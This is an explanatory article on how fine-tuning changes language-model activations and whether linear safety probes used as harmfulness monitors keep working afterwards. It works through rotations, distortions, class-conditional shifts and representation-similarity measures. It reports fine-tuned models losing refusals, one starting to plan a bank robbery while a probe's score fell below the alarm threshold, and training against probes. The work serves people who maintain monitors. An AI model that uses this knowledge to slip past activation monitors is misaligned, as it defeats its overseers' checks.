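# Does Fine-Tuning Rotate or Distort a Model's Representations, and Can Probes Be Reused Afterwards?

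## What does a probe read, and why might a model update break it?

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and predicts a property of the text or of the model's behaviour, such as whether a request is harmful. Developers use probes as monitors largely because they add little computation, since the model already produces the activations they read. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job. Its findings informed the probes that Google now runs on user-facing versions of its Gemini model.

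A probe is trained on activations from one checkpoint, which is a saved version of the model's weights. Developers keep updating their models, and an update that changes the weights also changes the activations, so the probe may become less accurate. How easily a developer can repair it depends on how the activations changed. If fine-tuning mostly rotates them, a simple alignment of the new activations with the old should restore the probe's accuracy, but if fine-tuning distorts them, alignment may recover only part of the lost accuracy.

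### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two main parts: an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector.

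The running sum is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the view of it as a shared channel that every layer reads and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the activation after layer ℓ, leaving out normalisation steps, as

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ_{k=1…ℓ} [ Attn_k(h_{k−1}) + MLP_k(h′_k) ]

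Here h_0 is the initial vector and h′_k is the stream after the attention module of layer k has added its output. Below, "activation" means the stream vector at one layer for one token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, an activation has 4,096 numbers.

The formula also explains why changes in earlier layers can affect a probe. Suppose an update alters only the weights of layer 5. Layer 5 now adds something different to the stream, and that difference remains in the sum. Layers 6 to 20 also compute their own additions from altered inputs. A probe at layer 20 therefore gets different activations even though layer 20's weights are unchanged.

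### A direction, an offset and a threshold

The simplest probes, and the most common in work on model updates, are linear. A linear probe computes a score

s(x) = w · x + b

from an activation x. The vector w is the probe's direction, and the dot product w · x measures how far x lies along it. The offset b is a single number that shifts all scores up or down. Add a threshold, above which the score raises an alarm, and the probe is a monitor.

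Tsatsos (2026) stresses in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that only movement along w affects a probe's score. If an update moves an activation by a vector Δ, the score changes by w · Δ. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 4,095 independent directions are at right angles to w, and the activation can move any distance along them without changing the score. A small change along w can therefore hurt a probe more than a much larger change at right angles to w.

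In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on several chat models to detect harmful requests. They collected 720 harmful requests from public safety benchmarks and 720 harmless ones from ordinary instruction data, and used 432 of each for training. One set of probes reads the last token of the chat template, the fixed text that marks the start of the assistant's turn. The model processes this token just before it answers, so a probe there could flag a harmful request in time to stop the answer. On the 288 held-out requests of each kind, the probes separated harmful from harmless almost perfectly.

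One of the harmful requests asks for instructions on robbing a bank. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses it, and the probes score it at 1.02 on a scale where the average harmless request scores 0 and the average harmful one scores 1. The researchers then fine-tuned the model briefly on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers. The fine-tuned model starts to plan the robbery, and the same probes score the request at 0.52. A monitor that flags scores above 0.6 would have caught this request before the update but not after.

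### How the direction is found

There are two standard ways to get w from labelled examples. Logistic regression, which Cao and colleagues used, turns the score into a probability with the function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) and then searches for the w and b that minimise the cross-entropy

−Σ_i [ y_i log σ(s(x_i)) + (1 − y_i) log(1 − σ(s(x_i))) ]

where y_i is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a harmless one. Confident mistakes cost the most. With a few hundred examples and thousands of coordinates, many different directions would fit the training set perfectly, so practitioners usually add a penalty on large weights. They also tend to standardise the activations first, subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Those means and deviations come from the old model and are part of the probe. Anyone who carries the probe over to a new checkpoint carries them over as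 well.

The other method averages the activations of the harmful examples and those of the harmless ones, and takes w to be the difference between the two means. This ignores how widely the examples scatter within each class, whereas logistic regression gives less weight to directions in which the scatter is large. The two methods can therefore return noticeably different directions from the same data, so when a study reports that "the harmfulness direction" has moved by some angle, that angle may depend on the method used. Tsatsos measures the angle between differences of means but transfers a probe fitted by logistic regression, whose direction may have moved by a different angle.

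Neither method determines the best threshold for a monitor. Logistic regression has a default threshold of zero, where the estimated probability of harm is one half, but this may not suit the traffic being monitored. Kramár and colleagues instead chose their threshold using separate validation data, and counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

### Why the ranking can survive while the threshold fails

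Researchers score probes in several ways, and after an update the scores can disagree.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC) is the chance that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. No threshold enters into it. The separation d′ is the distance between the mean scores of the two classes, divided by the spread of scores within the classes. If both classes have bell-shaped (Gaussian) scores with the same spread, one figure gives the other:

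AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The reason is short. Take a random harmful score minus a random harmless one, in units of the common spread. The result is itself Gaussian, with mean d′ and spread √2, and AUROC is the chance that it comes out positive. Cao and colleagues also report retention, which is d′ on the new checkpoint divided by d′ on the old.

Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate is closer to what an operator cares about. The operator sets the threshold so that, say, 1% of harmless requests trigger an alarm, then measures the share of harmful requests caught. The allowed rate has to be low because most traffic is harmless. At 1%, a million harmless requests produce 10,000 false alarms.

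These figures can diverge. Suppose, for example, that the scores in both classes are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and that the old threshold is 2.33, which gives a 1% false-alarm rate on the old model.

| | Mean score, harmless | Mean score, harmful | d′ | AUROC | Recall, old threshold | Recall, threshold reset to 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.998 | 95% | 95% |
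| Both classes fall by 2 | −2 | 2 | 4 | 0.998 | 37% | 95% |
| Only harmful requests fall, by 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.961 | 57% | 57% |

When the scores of both classes fall by the same amount, AUROC and d′ don't change, but the monitor misses almost two thirds of the harmful requests. Moving the threshold fully restores recall. When only the harmful requests' scores fall, the two classes overlap more, so setting a new threshold at the same false-alarm rate does not help. AUROC is compressed near its upper end, so it drops by fewer than four points even though recall falls from 95% to 57%.

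Both patterns occur in real models. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports the first. After a model was trained against a probe, the average scores of harmful and benign answers both fell, and the harmful average crossed the fixed boundary, but the classes stayed separable. The fine-tuned models of Cao and colleagues show the second pattern, a class-conditional shift, at the last token before the answer. But their classes started so far apart that the overlap stayed small, and a new threshold would still have separated them.

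### What counts as an update

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of inputs and desired outputs. The examples may come from people or from another model, and when a stronger model writes them, this is a form of distillation. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Either method can change every weight in the network.

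Often developers change far fewer. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves an original weight matrix W as it is and trains an addition to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) B A

B is a tall, thin matrix with r columns, A is a short, wide matrix with r rows, and α is a fixed scaling factor. Cao and colleagues used r = 16. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The addition can be kept as a separate adapter or merged into W, with the same result up to rounding. Although the change to each weight matrix is low-rank, the combined change to the activations need not be low-rank or small, because adapters in dozens of layers all add to the same stream, with nonlinear steps in between.

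Basic quantization uses no new training examples. It stores each weight in fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16, so that the model takes less memory. It is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, and it changes the activations only through rounding error. In QLoRA, the developer quantizes the model and then trains a LoRA adapter on top of it. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested probes across twelve updates from these families and found that LoRA and QLoRA often made them stale, while quantization alone rarely did.

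### Train a new probe, or keep the old one?

If the labelled texts are still available, training a new probe is usually the right way to replace an outdated one. This means running the texts through the new model, recording the activations and fitting the probe to them. Even *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), a study of moving probes between models, recommends retraining in that case.

Fitting a new probe is easier than preparing for it and validating it. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, note that a new model may also require labelled activations, a choice of layer and a fresh round of validation. The labels can be expensive. Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts curate and label some of their data, and tested their probes on nine separate measures of error, covering inputs from ordinary coding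 traffic to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). Teams also don't know beforehand how many labels they will need, a problem that motivates *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026). Sometimes the original texts are unavailable because someone has deleted them, privacy rules prevent their transfer, or they belong to an outside vendor. If the probe predicts the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse, the old labels may be wrong for the new model, and someone then has to collect and judge new answers before fitting the probe.

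That leaves a developer with three options after an update. Write x′ for an activation from the new checkpoint.

- A frozen probe is the old probe applied unchanged. Its score is w · x′ + b, and it needs no new data.
- A refit probe has a new direction and offset, w′ · x′ + b′, fitted with labels on the new activations.
- A realigned probe keeps the old w and b but first maps the new activation back towards the old space: w · A(x′) + b. To find the map A, one runs a set of unlabelled texts, the anchors, through both models and matches the activations. No labels are necessary, but the old model's activations on those texts are.

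Comparing the three also helps diagnose what the update did. If the frozen probe fails but the refit probe works, the information is still linearly encoded, but the encoding has changed. If the refit probe also fails, a linear readout can no longer recover the information at that layer and token, though it may survive elsewhere or in a form that only a nonlinear probe can detect. Cao and colleagues point out that a working probe shows what information the activations carry, not whether the model uses it.

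If the information has moved, the change may be a rotation, which keeps every distance between activations the same. The harmful and harmless examples still form the same two clouds with the same gap between them, but in a different orientation, and the reverse rotation restores all the old scores. Other changes can't be undone this way. If the harmful requests move closer to the harmless ones while the harmless ones stay put, the gap shrinks, and no rotation can widen it again.

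## Which changes in a representation can a probe survive?

If we know how an update changed the activations, we can use linear algebra to calculate the frozen probe's new scores and determine whether another linear probe could match its original performance. Real updates mix several kinds of change, but these are easier to analyze one at a time.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, horizontal and vertical. Harmless requests have a Gaussian distribution centered at (−1, 0), and harmful ones have a Gaussian distribution centered at (1, 0). Both distributions have a standard deviation of 0.5 horizontally and 2 vertically, so each class forms a tall, narrow cloud. The probe's score is the horizontal coordinate, with w = (1, 0) and b = 0, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score is above 0. The class means are 2 apart along w and the standard deviation along w is 0.5, so d′ = 4 and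 AUROC is about 0.998. The monitor catches 97.7% of harmful requests and raises false alarms on 2.3% of harmless ones.

### Rotations and shifts

Suppose an update applies the same orthogonal matrix R to every activation and adds the same vector t:

x′ = R x + t

The transpose of an orthogonal matrix is its inverse, so x = Rᵀ(x′ − t). Putting this into the old probe's score gives

w · x + b = (Rw) · x′ + b − (Rw) · t

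The right-hand side is a linear probe on the new activations, with direction Rw and offset b − (Rw) · t. It gives every request the same score as before the update.

The frozen probe, which still uses w, does worse when both clouds rotate by 30 degrees about the origin. The gap between the class means along w shrinks only from 2 to 1.73, but the spread along w more than doubles, from 0.5 to 1.09, because it now includes part of the clouds' larger vertical spread. As a result, d′ falls from 4 to about 1.59, which gives an AUROC of about 0.87. Rotating w by the same 30 degrees brings d′ back to 4. If the clouds had been round, with a spread of 0.5 in every direction, the frozen probe would have kept a d′ of 3.46.

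The angle between the old and new directions is therefore a poor guide to the damage. An appendix of *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) analyses a probe for shape that is trained on red objects and used on blue ones. The gap between the blue class means along the probe is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the red and blue shape directions. At a cosine of 1 the whole gap carries over, at 0 none of it does, and at a negative cosine the probe ranks the shapes the wrong way round. In the rotated example the cosine is 0.87, which suggests a loss of 13%, but d′ falls by 60% because it also depends on scatter, which the cosine doesn't measure.

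If both clouds instead move 1 to the right without rotating, AUROC stays at 0.998, but the harmless requests now centre on a score of 0, so half of them trigger false alarms. Changing the offset from 0 to −1 fixes the monitor. If both classes moved together, the operator can find this correction by measuring how far the scores have moved on harmless traffic alone.

### Distortions that a new direction can absorb

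The derivation above did not need R to preserve distances. It only needed R to be invertible. Let the update be x′ = A x + t, where A is any invertible matrix, and write A⁻ᵀ for the inverse of its transpose. Then

w · x + b = (A⁻ᵀw) · x′ + b − (A⁻ᵀw) · t

For a rotation R, A⁻ᵀ is also R. For a stretch or a shear, A⁻ᵀ differs from A but still exists. So as long as an update doesn't completely collapse any direction, some linear probe on the new activations reproduces all the old scores, no matter how much the update distorts distances.

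Lee and Kondor (2026) show in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that if an invertible map g turns old activations into new ones, replacing the probe f with f ∘ g⁻¹ keeps its scores the same. They also prove that if two models give identical output scores on every input, their final-layer activations differ only by an invertible linear map, provided that the activations span the whole space and the output matrix has full rank. This map need not be a rotation, so two models could behave identically and differ by a large distortion at the last layer, and a probe for one could still be converted for the other. The theorem does not cover the middle layers, where many monitors are placed. Fine-tuning also usually changes the outputs, though an approximate version of the theorem covers models whose outputs nearly agree.

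If the update is a shear that adds half of each activation's vertical coordinate to its horizontal one, the upright clouds lean to the right. The frozen probe's d′ drops to 1.79 and its AUROC to 0.90, almost as low as after the rotation. The repaired direction, A⁻ᵀw = (1, −0.5), subtracts the half that the update added and restores every old score.

Refitting the probe with the difference between the class means will miss this direction. The shear leaves both means unchanged, so their difference still points along (1, 0) and the refitted probe is identical to the frozen one, with the same d′ of 1.79. A linear update A multiplies the difference of means by A, but the probe has to be multiplied by A⁻ᵀ. The two agree for every old direction only if A is orthogonal. Logistic regression accounts for the scatter and, with enough data, would find (1, −0.5). Someone who tracked only the difference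 of means would conclude that the harmfulness direction had not moved, although the frozen probe had lost more than half of its separation.

A suitable direction can exist and still be hard to find. If an update shrinks some direction to a hundredth of its length, A⁻ᵀ stretches it a hundredfold, which also magnifies errors in the estimate. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, which tested moving probes between different models, flexible maps matched the anchors more closely than rotations did but transferred the probes less well.

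Some probes also have no exact counterpart of the same form after a rotation. A probe that uses only fifty coordinates will generally need nearly all the coordinates afterwards. Lee and Kondor tested the equivalent problem with quadratic probes, which add squares and products of coordinates to the linear terms. They converted a full quadratic probe to the new coordinates under 20 random invertible maps, and its test scores matched the originals to about eleven decimal places. A probe restricted to the fifty terms that had mattered most in the old coordinates did far worse than a constant guess.

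### Movement at right angles to the probe

A probe's score changes only when an activation moves along w. A frozen probe therefore survives any update for which w · x′ = w · x for every request, even if the update moves each activation by a different amount or at random. For a linear update without a shift, x′ = Ax, this condition becomes Aᵀw = w.

Tripling the vertical axis in the example meets this condition. The clouds go from four times as tall as they are wide to twelve times. The distances between activations change by different factors, so no rotation can restore them. But every request keeps its horizontal coordinate, so the probe's scores stay the same. Cao and colleagues found something close to this in real models whose refusals had weakened. At the last token of the request, activations moved by a median of 0.54 times the distance between the class means, but the frozen probes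 separated the classes as well as before.

Lee and Kondor extend the idea to several probes. They call the directions at right angles to all the probes the probe-invisible subspace. For example, eleven independent probes on an activation of 4,096 numbers leave 4,085 dimensions invisible. The activation can therefore change along most dimensions without affecting any of the probes.

A change that doesn't affect a probe's output can still make the next update more damaging. Rotating the stretched clouds by 30 degrees lowers the frozen probe's d′ to 0.57, compared with 1.59 for the same rotation without the stretch, because the clouds now have three times as much vertical scatter for the probe to pick up.

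### The best refit probe is the ceiling

If a realigned probe uses a linear map with a shift, x′ ↦ M x′ + c, its score is

w · (M x′ + c) + b = (Mᵀw) · x′ + (w · c + b)

This is a weighted sum of the new activation's coordinates plus a constant, so a realigned linear probe is itself a linear probe on the new activations. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* combines the map and the probe in advance, so that running the monitor takes one dot product and storing it takes 16 kilobytes.

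It follows that linear realignment can't beat the best possible refit probe. The search for a refit probe covers all directions and offsets, including the one that realignment produces. Under the assumption that both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ (the matrix that records their scatter in every direction), there is a formula for how high this ceiling is. Write Δμ for the difference between the class means. A probe with direction v has

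d′ = (v · Δμ) / √(vᵀΣv)

and the largest value that any v can reach is

D = √(Δμᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δμ)

which is the Mahalanobis distance between the classes, a distance measured in units of their scatter. The best direction is v = Σ⁻¹Δμ. Under an invertible update, Δμ becomes AΔμ and Σ becomes AΣAᵀ. Substituting these into the formula makes every A cancel, so D stays the same. If D has fallen, then the update cannot have acted on both classes as one invertible linear map with a shift.

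The best refit probe sets the ceiling, but a particular refit probe may fall short of it. With few labels, realigning an old probe can work better than refitting. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, a probe transferred from another model did as well on a set of mathematics problems as one trained on 57 labelled examples from the new model. On safe and unsafe prompts, a probe trained on only about four labelled examples matched the transferred one. The ceiling also does not apply to a nonlinear alignment map, because the map turns a linear probe into a nonlinear one.

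Comparing a refit probe with the frozen one shows roughly how much a linear realignment could recover at best. In models whose refusals had weakened, Cao and colleagues found that the frozen probe kept a median of 0.38 of its original separation at the last token before the answer, while a refit probe kept 0.67. On those figures, realignment could recover about half of the loss. Duan found a larger recovery, with retrained probes regaining most of what the frozen ones had lost.

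### What realignment cannot restore

In a class-conditional shift, the update moves one class and leaves the other where it was:

x′ = x for a harmless request
x′ = x + m for a harmful request

In the example, m = (−1, 0) moves the harmful mean from (1, 0) to (0, 0). This halves the gap between the means but leaves the scatter unchanged, so d′ falls from 4 to 2 and AUROC falls to 0.92. The monitor now misses half of the harmful requests. The ceiling D also falls to 2, so the frozen direction is the best available.

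To reverse the shift, we would have to subtract m from the harmful requests alone, so we would already need to know which requests are harmful. A new activation at (−0.5, 0) could come from a harmless request that has not moved or from a harmful one that used to be at (0.5, 0), and no function of the activation alone can tell these apart. Anchors made of ordinary text would not help either, because ordinary text did not move and an alignment fitted to it would not correct the shift.

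The damage depends on the direction of the shift. If the harmful mean had moved to (−1, 8), directly above the harmless one, the frozen probe would do no better than chance. A probe refit on the vertical coordinate would still reach a d′ of 4, because a gap of 8 with a spread of 2 gives the same ratio as the original gap of 2 with a spread of 0.5. So a class-conditional shift makes even a refit probe less accurate when it brings the classes closer together relative to their spread. Otherwise, it may only change the direction that separates them.

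Random noise also lowers the best performance a probe can reach. If the update adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the horizontal coordinate, the spread along w grows to 0.71 and d′ falls to 2.83. The noise doesn't change the averages, but no map can subtract it from an individual activation unless its value is known.

In the extreme case, an update merges the classes. Setting the horizontal coordinate to zero gives both classes the same distribution on the same vertical line, so AUROC drops to 0.5 for any probe. The matrix A for this update has no inverse, but some updates without an inverse leave this probe's scores unchanged. Setting the vertical coordinate to zero, for example, removes half of the coordinates without changing any score. For any linear update, invertible or not, a probe with the old scores exists if and only if some direction w′ satisfies Aᵀw′ =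 w.

### Equal distances, different behaviour

A rotation keeps every distance and loses no information, but whether the model behaves as before depends on the rest of the network. Later layers apply fixed weights to the stream, much as a frozen probe applies a fixed w.

Rotating a model's activations does not change its output if the weights rotate to match. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models in 4-bit precision, relies on this. It rotates the activations between layers and applies matching rotations to the weights that read from and write to the residual stream, so that the rotations cancel. This works with RMSNorm, a normalisation step between layers that divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, because rotation does not change that size. LayerNorm, an older alternative, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for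 Large Language Models* (2026) notes, this singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), so a model with LayerNorm has to be rewritten before the method works. The cancellation is exact only if the input embeddings, all the layers and the output head share one rotation, as *ARO* (2026) states.

Such a model gives the same answers as before, apart from rounding, but a frozen probe may fail completely on it. In thousands of dimensions, a random rotation turns w almost exactly perpendicular to its original direction. Anyone who knows the rotation can apply it to w and recover the old scores, but they can't tell from the model's unchanged behaviour that this is necessary.

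An uncompensated rotation, by contrast, preserves the distances but changes the behaviour. Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026) tested rotations of this kind in *A Step Towards Forgetting*. They taught OLMo-1B, a small open model, to associate 32 numbered objects with the answers "red" and "blue". They then trained it on a second set of associations and looked for single training steps that damaged the first set. On the 16 objects held out for testing, one such step raised the loss on the old associations from 0.086 to 0.376 and cut accuracy from 100% to 50%, the level expected from guessing.

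The researchers recorded the first layer's activations for the other 16 objects before and after that step, then fitted the rotation that best mapped the new activations back to the old ones. They applied this rotation to the held-out objects' activations and ran the rest of the damaged network unchanged. The loss fell to 0.110, reversing 91.6% of the increase, and accuracy returned to 100%. The rotation preserved the distances between activations up to rounding. Random rotations through the same angles changed the loss by less than 0.02, so the improvement depended on the rotation's orientation.

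They also applied the fitted rotation to the model's activations from before the damaging step. This raised the loss from 0.086 to 0.136, even though the rotation destroyed no information and changed no distances.

Ruscio and colleagues tried twelve combinations of training step and layer in OLMo, and accuracy recovered only in the case above. The fitted rotation lowered the loss in eight combinations and raised it in four. In Pythia, another family of open models, the rotations changed the loss by less than 0.003. The recovery in OLMo does not show that the damaging step was itself a rotation. On the held-out objects, the rotated activations lay slightly further from their old positions than the unrotated ones did.

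### Rotation and transfer are separate questions

The table lists the cases of the two-dimensional example. The last column gives the ceiling D, the best separation any linear probe could reach after the change.

| Change | Isometry? | Frozen d′ | Frozen AUROC | False alarms, old threshold | Recall, old threshold | Best linear d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4 | 0.998 | 2.3% | 97.7% | 4 |
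| Rotate by 30° | yes | 1.59 | 0.87 | 21% | 79% | 4 |
| Shift right by 1 | yes | 4 | 0.998 | 50% | almost 100% | 4 |
| Triple the vertical axis | no | 4 | 0.998 | 2.3% | 97.7% | 4 |
| Shear | no | 1.79 | 0.90 | 19% | 81% | 4 |
| Add horizontal noise | no | 2.83 | 0.98 | 8% | 92% | 2.83 |
| Move only the harmful mean to (0, 0) | no | 2 | 0.92 | 2.3% | 50% | 2 |

A frozen probe can fail badly after an isometry, such as a rotation, yet remain just as accurate after a distortion. The best accuracy a retrained probe can reach depends on whether fine-tuning applies the same invertible map to both classes.

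Some rotation can always bring a single probe to the ceiling, even after a distortion, because a rotation can turn any direction into any other. In the sheared example, turning w by 26.6 degrees gives it the direction of (1, −0.5) and restores d′ to 4. But the rotation that best matches the whole sheared clouds to the old ones, with equal numbers from each class, turns w by only 21 degrees and reaches a d′ of 3.6. Restoring several probes with one rotation is harder still, because a distortion can change the angles between their best directions, and a rotation preserves angles.

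Evidence that fine-tuning rotates activations would therefore show that a probe trained beforehand can be repaired, but not that it still works unchanged. If fine-tuning instead distorts them, determining either would require measuring the changes along the probe's direction and in the gap between the classes.

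## How are two checkpoints' representations compared, and what does each measure miss?

With real checkpoints, researchers have to infer the update's effect from activations. They run the same n texts through both models and record one activation per text, at the same layer and token. The original model's activations form the rows of a matrix X with p columns, one per coordinate, and the fine-tuned model's activations form Y in the same way. A similarity measure reduces X and Y to a single number. The measures differ mainly in which changes to the activations do not affect that number.

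‖X‖_F is the Frobenius norm of X, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Unless stated otherwise, X and Y are centred, so every column has a mean of zero.

### Measures tied to the original coordinates

The simplest measure is the relative displacement, usually taken without centring:

‖Y − X‖_F / ‖X‖_F

Measuring the raw displacement between two checkpoints' representations makes sense for a fine-tuned model because training started from the old weights, so the two models' coordinates correspond. But raw displacement adds up every kind of movement, and *PEFT-Arena*, a comparison of fine-tuning methods, notes that it does not distinguish rotation-like movement from distortion (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026).

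Cosine similarity compares only the directions of a text's two activations:

cos(x_i, y_i) = x_i · y_i / (‖x_i‖ ‖y_i‖)

Without centring, the cosine similarity between activations can be misleadingly high. Suppose all activations share a common vector ten times as long as the part that varies from text to text, and the varying parts are at right angles to that vector and to each other. Two activations from unrelated texts then have a cosine of 100/101, or about 0.99.

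A third option compares subspaces. Take the k principal directions along which each checkpoint's activations vary most, and write them as the columns of U for the old model and V for the new one. The angles between the two subspaces satisfy

cos θ_i = σ_i(UᵀV)

where σ_i is the i-th singular value. These angles do not register anything that happens inside the subspace, or outside both. They also don't separate rotation from distortion. In the two-dimensional example, the leading direction is vertical. The 30-degree rotation tilts it by 30 degrees, and the shear tilts it by 33.

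### Measures that ignore rotation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the old coordinates and a weighted sum of the new ones that correlate as strongly as possible across the texts. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If Q_X and Q_Y are orthonormal bases for the columns of X and Y, the correlations are the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y, and a common summary is their mean square:

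R²_CCA = ‖Q_YᵀQ_X‖_F² / p

CCA gives a perfect score after any invertible linear map, including the shear and the vertical stretch, so it suits the question of whether some linear probe could still reproduce the old scores. However, *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proved that any measure with this property is uninformative once the activations have at least as many dimensions as there are texts. An invertible map can carry any n linearly independent points to any other n, so every pair of representations looks equally similar. For activations of 4,096 numbers, CCA needs well over 4,096 texts.

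Kornblith and colleagues proposed linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖_F² / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F)

CKA first compares texts with each other inside each model. The matrix XXᵀ holds the dot product of every pair of texts' representations in one model, and YYᵀ holds the same for the other. Rotating a model's representations doesn't change these dot products. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices when each is treated as one long vector, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains. It runs from 0 to 1.

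The Procrustes residual comes from the rotation (or reflection) R that brings the new activations closest to the old:

d = min_R ‖YR − X‖_F / ‖X‖_F

The best R can be computed exactly as UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of YᵀX. The squared distance that remains is ‖X‖_F² + ‖Y‖_F² − 2‖YᵀX‖_*, where ‖·‖_* is the sum of the singular values. Huang and colleagues use this version. If both matrices are first scaled to norm 1, the remaining distance becomes a shape metric, √(2 − 2‖YᵀX‖_*), which runs from 0 to √2. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) reports the shape metric alongside 1 − CKA.

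Gram distortion also compares texts within each model. Let G_X hold the cosine similarity between every pair of texts in the old model, and let G_Y hold the same similarities in the new model. One way to write the distortion is ‖G_Y − G_X‖_F / ‖G_X‖_F.

The table shows which changes each measure ignores.

| Measure | Shift | Rotation | Common scale | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
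| Relative displacement | no | no | no | no |
| Cosine similarity, old with new | no | no | yes | no |
| Angles between principal subspaces | yes | no | yes | no |
| CCA | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Procrustes residual, divided by the old norm | yes | yes | no | no |
| Procrustes shape metric | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Gram distortion | only if centred | yes | yes | no |

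### A ladder of maps

No single score separates rotation from distortion. A score that ignores rotation can't show how much rotation there was, and a score that registers rotation mixes it with everything else. The way round this is to fit several maps from the new activations back to the old, each more flexible than the last, and to see how much error each one removes:

- identity: leave x′ as it is
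- shift: x′ − x̄′ + x̄, which matches the two means
- rotation: R(x′ − x̄′) + x̄, with R from orthogonal Procrustes
- rotation with scale: sR(x′ − x̄′) + x̄, with one number s for all directions
- general linear: M(x′ − x̄′) + x̄, with M from least squares

The maps have to be fitted on one set of texts and compared on another. Each map's error is the sum of squared distances between the mapped and the old activations, divided by the sum of squared distances between the old activations and their mean. The drop in error from the shift to the rotation measures the rotational part of the change, and the further drop from the rotation to the general linear map measures linear distortion. The remaining error comes from noise, nonlinear change or movement that depends on the class.

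The table shows the ladder for the two-dimensional example, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests and enough texts to make the fitting error negligible. The last two columns give CKA and the frozen probe's separation, which was 4 before the update.

| Change | Identity | Shift | Rotation | Rotation and scale | General linear | CKA | Frozen d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate by 30° | 27% | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1.59 |
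| Shift right by 1 | 19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1 | 4 |
| Triple the vertical axis | 305% | 305% | 305% | 10% | 0% | 0.96 | 4 |
| Shear | 19% | 19% | 5% | 4% | 0% | 0.95 | 1.79 |
| Add horizontal noise | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% | 0.98 | 2.83 |
| Move only the harmful mean to (0, 0) | 9.5% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.5% | 2.4% | 0.98 | 2 |

The shift and the shear displace the activations equally, and only the higher rungs distinguish them. A rotation removes almost three quarters of the shear's error, because any invertible linear map combines a rotation or reflection with stretches along perpendicular axes, and the ladder counts the first part as rotation. A large rotational part therefore doesn't mean that the update was a rotation.

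Neither CKA nor the error predicts what happens to the probe. Tripling the vertical axis produces by far the largest error but doesn't harm the probe. Moving the harmful mean halves d′, yet CKA is higher than after the vertical stretch. In that last row, the general linear map halves the error without helping the probe, because it stretches the horizontal axis by half, which widens the gap between the classes and the scatter within them by the same factor.

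Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Alignment Tax*, condenses part of the ladder into one figure, the Procrustes reduction:

ρ = 1 − (distance left after the best rotation and scaling) / (distance before)

Raju applied it to models of proteins and DNA, comparing one model's activations on clean and altered sequences rather than comparing two checkpoints. A reduction in distance below 2% counts as internal fracture, which no rotation can undo, and one above 4% counts as coherent drift. The largest protein model reached about 5% when 1% of a sequence's amino acids changed. But a 5% reduction leaves 95% of the distance, so "drift" describes only a small part of the movement. Combining rotation with scale also makes it unclear which of them reduced the distance. Tripling the vertical axis in the example gives a reduction of 82%, all of it from scaling.

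### High-variance directions dominate the scores

Residual-stream activations usually vary far more along some directions than along others. Suppose one direction has a variance of 50 and 500 others have a variance of 0.1 each, for a total of 100, and harmful and harmless requests differ only along one of the low-variance directions. An update that sets the coordinate along that direction to zero reduces any probe for harmfulness to chance accuracy, but the Procrustes residual is only √(0.1/100), or 3.2%, and CKA is still 0.999998.

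CKA is the more extreme of the two because it weights directions by the product of their variances in the two models. Kornblith and colleagues show this by rewriting it as

CKA = Σ_i Σ_j λ_i λ′_j (u_i · u′_j)² / √(Σ λ_i² · Σ λ′_j²)

where λ_i is proportional to the variance along the i-th principal direction of the old model, u_i is the unit vector of the texts' coordinates along it, and the primes mark the new model. If the update erases all 500 small directions, and with them half of the total variance, CKA is still 0.999. The Procrustes residual rises to 71%.

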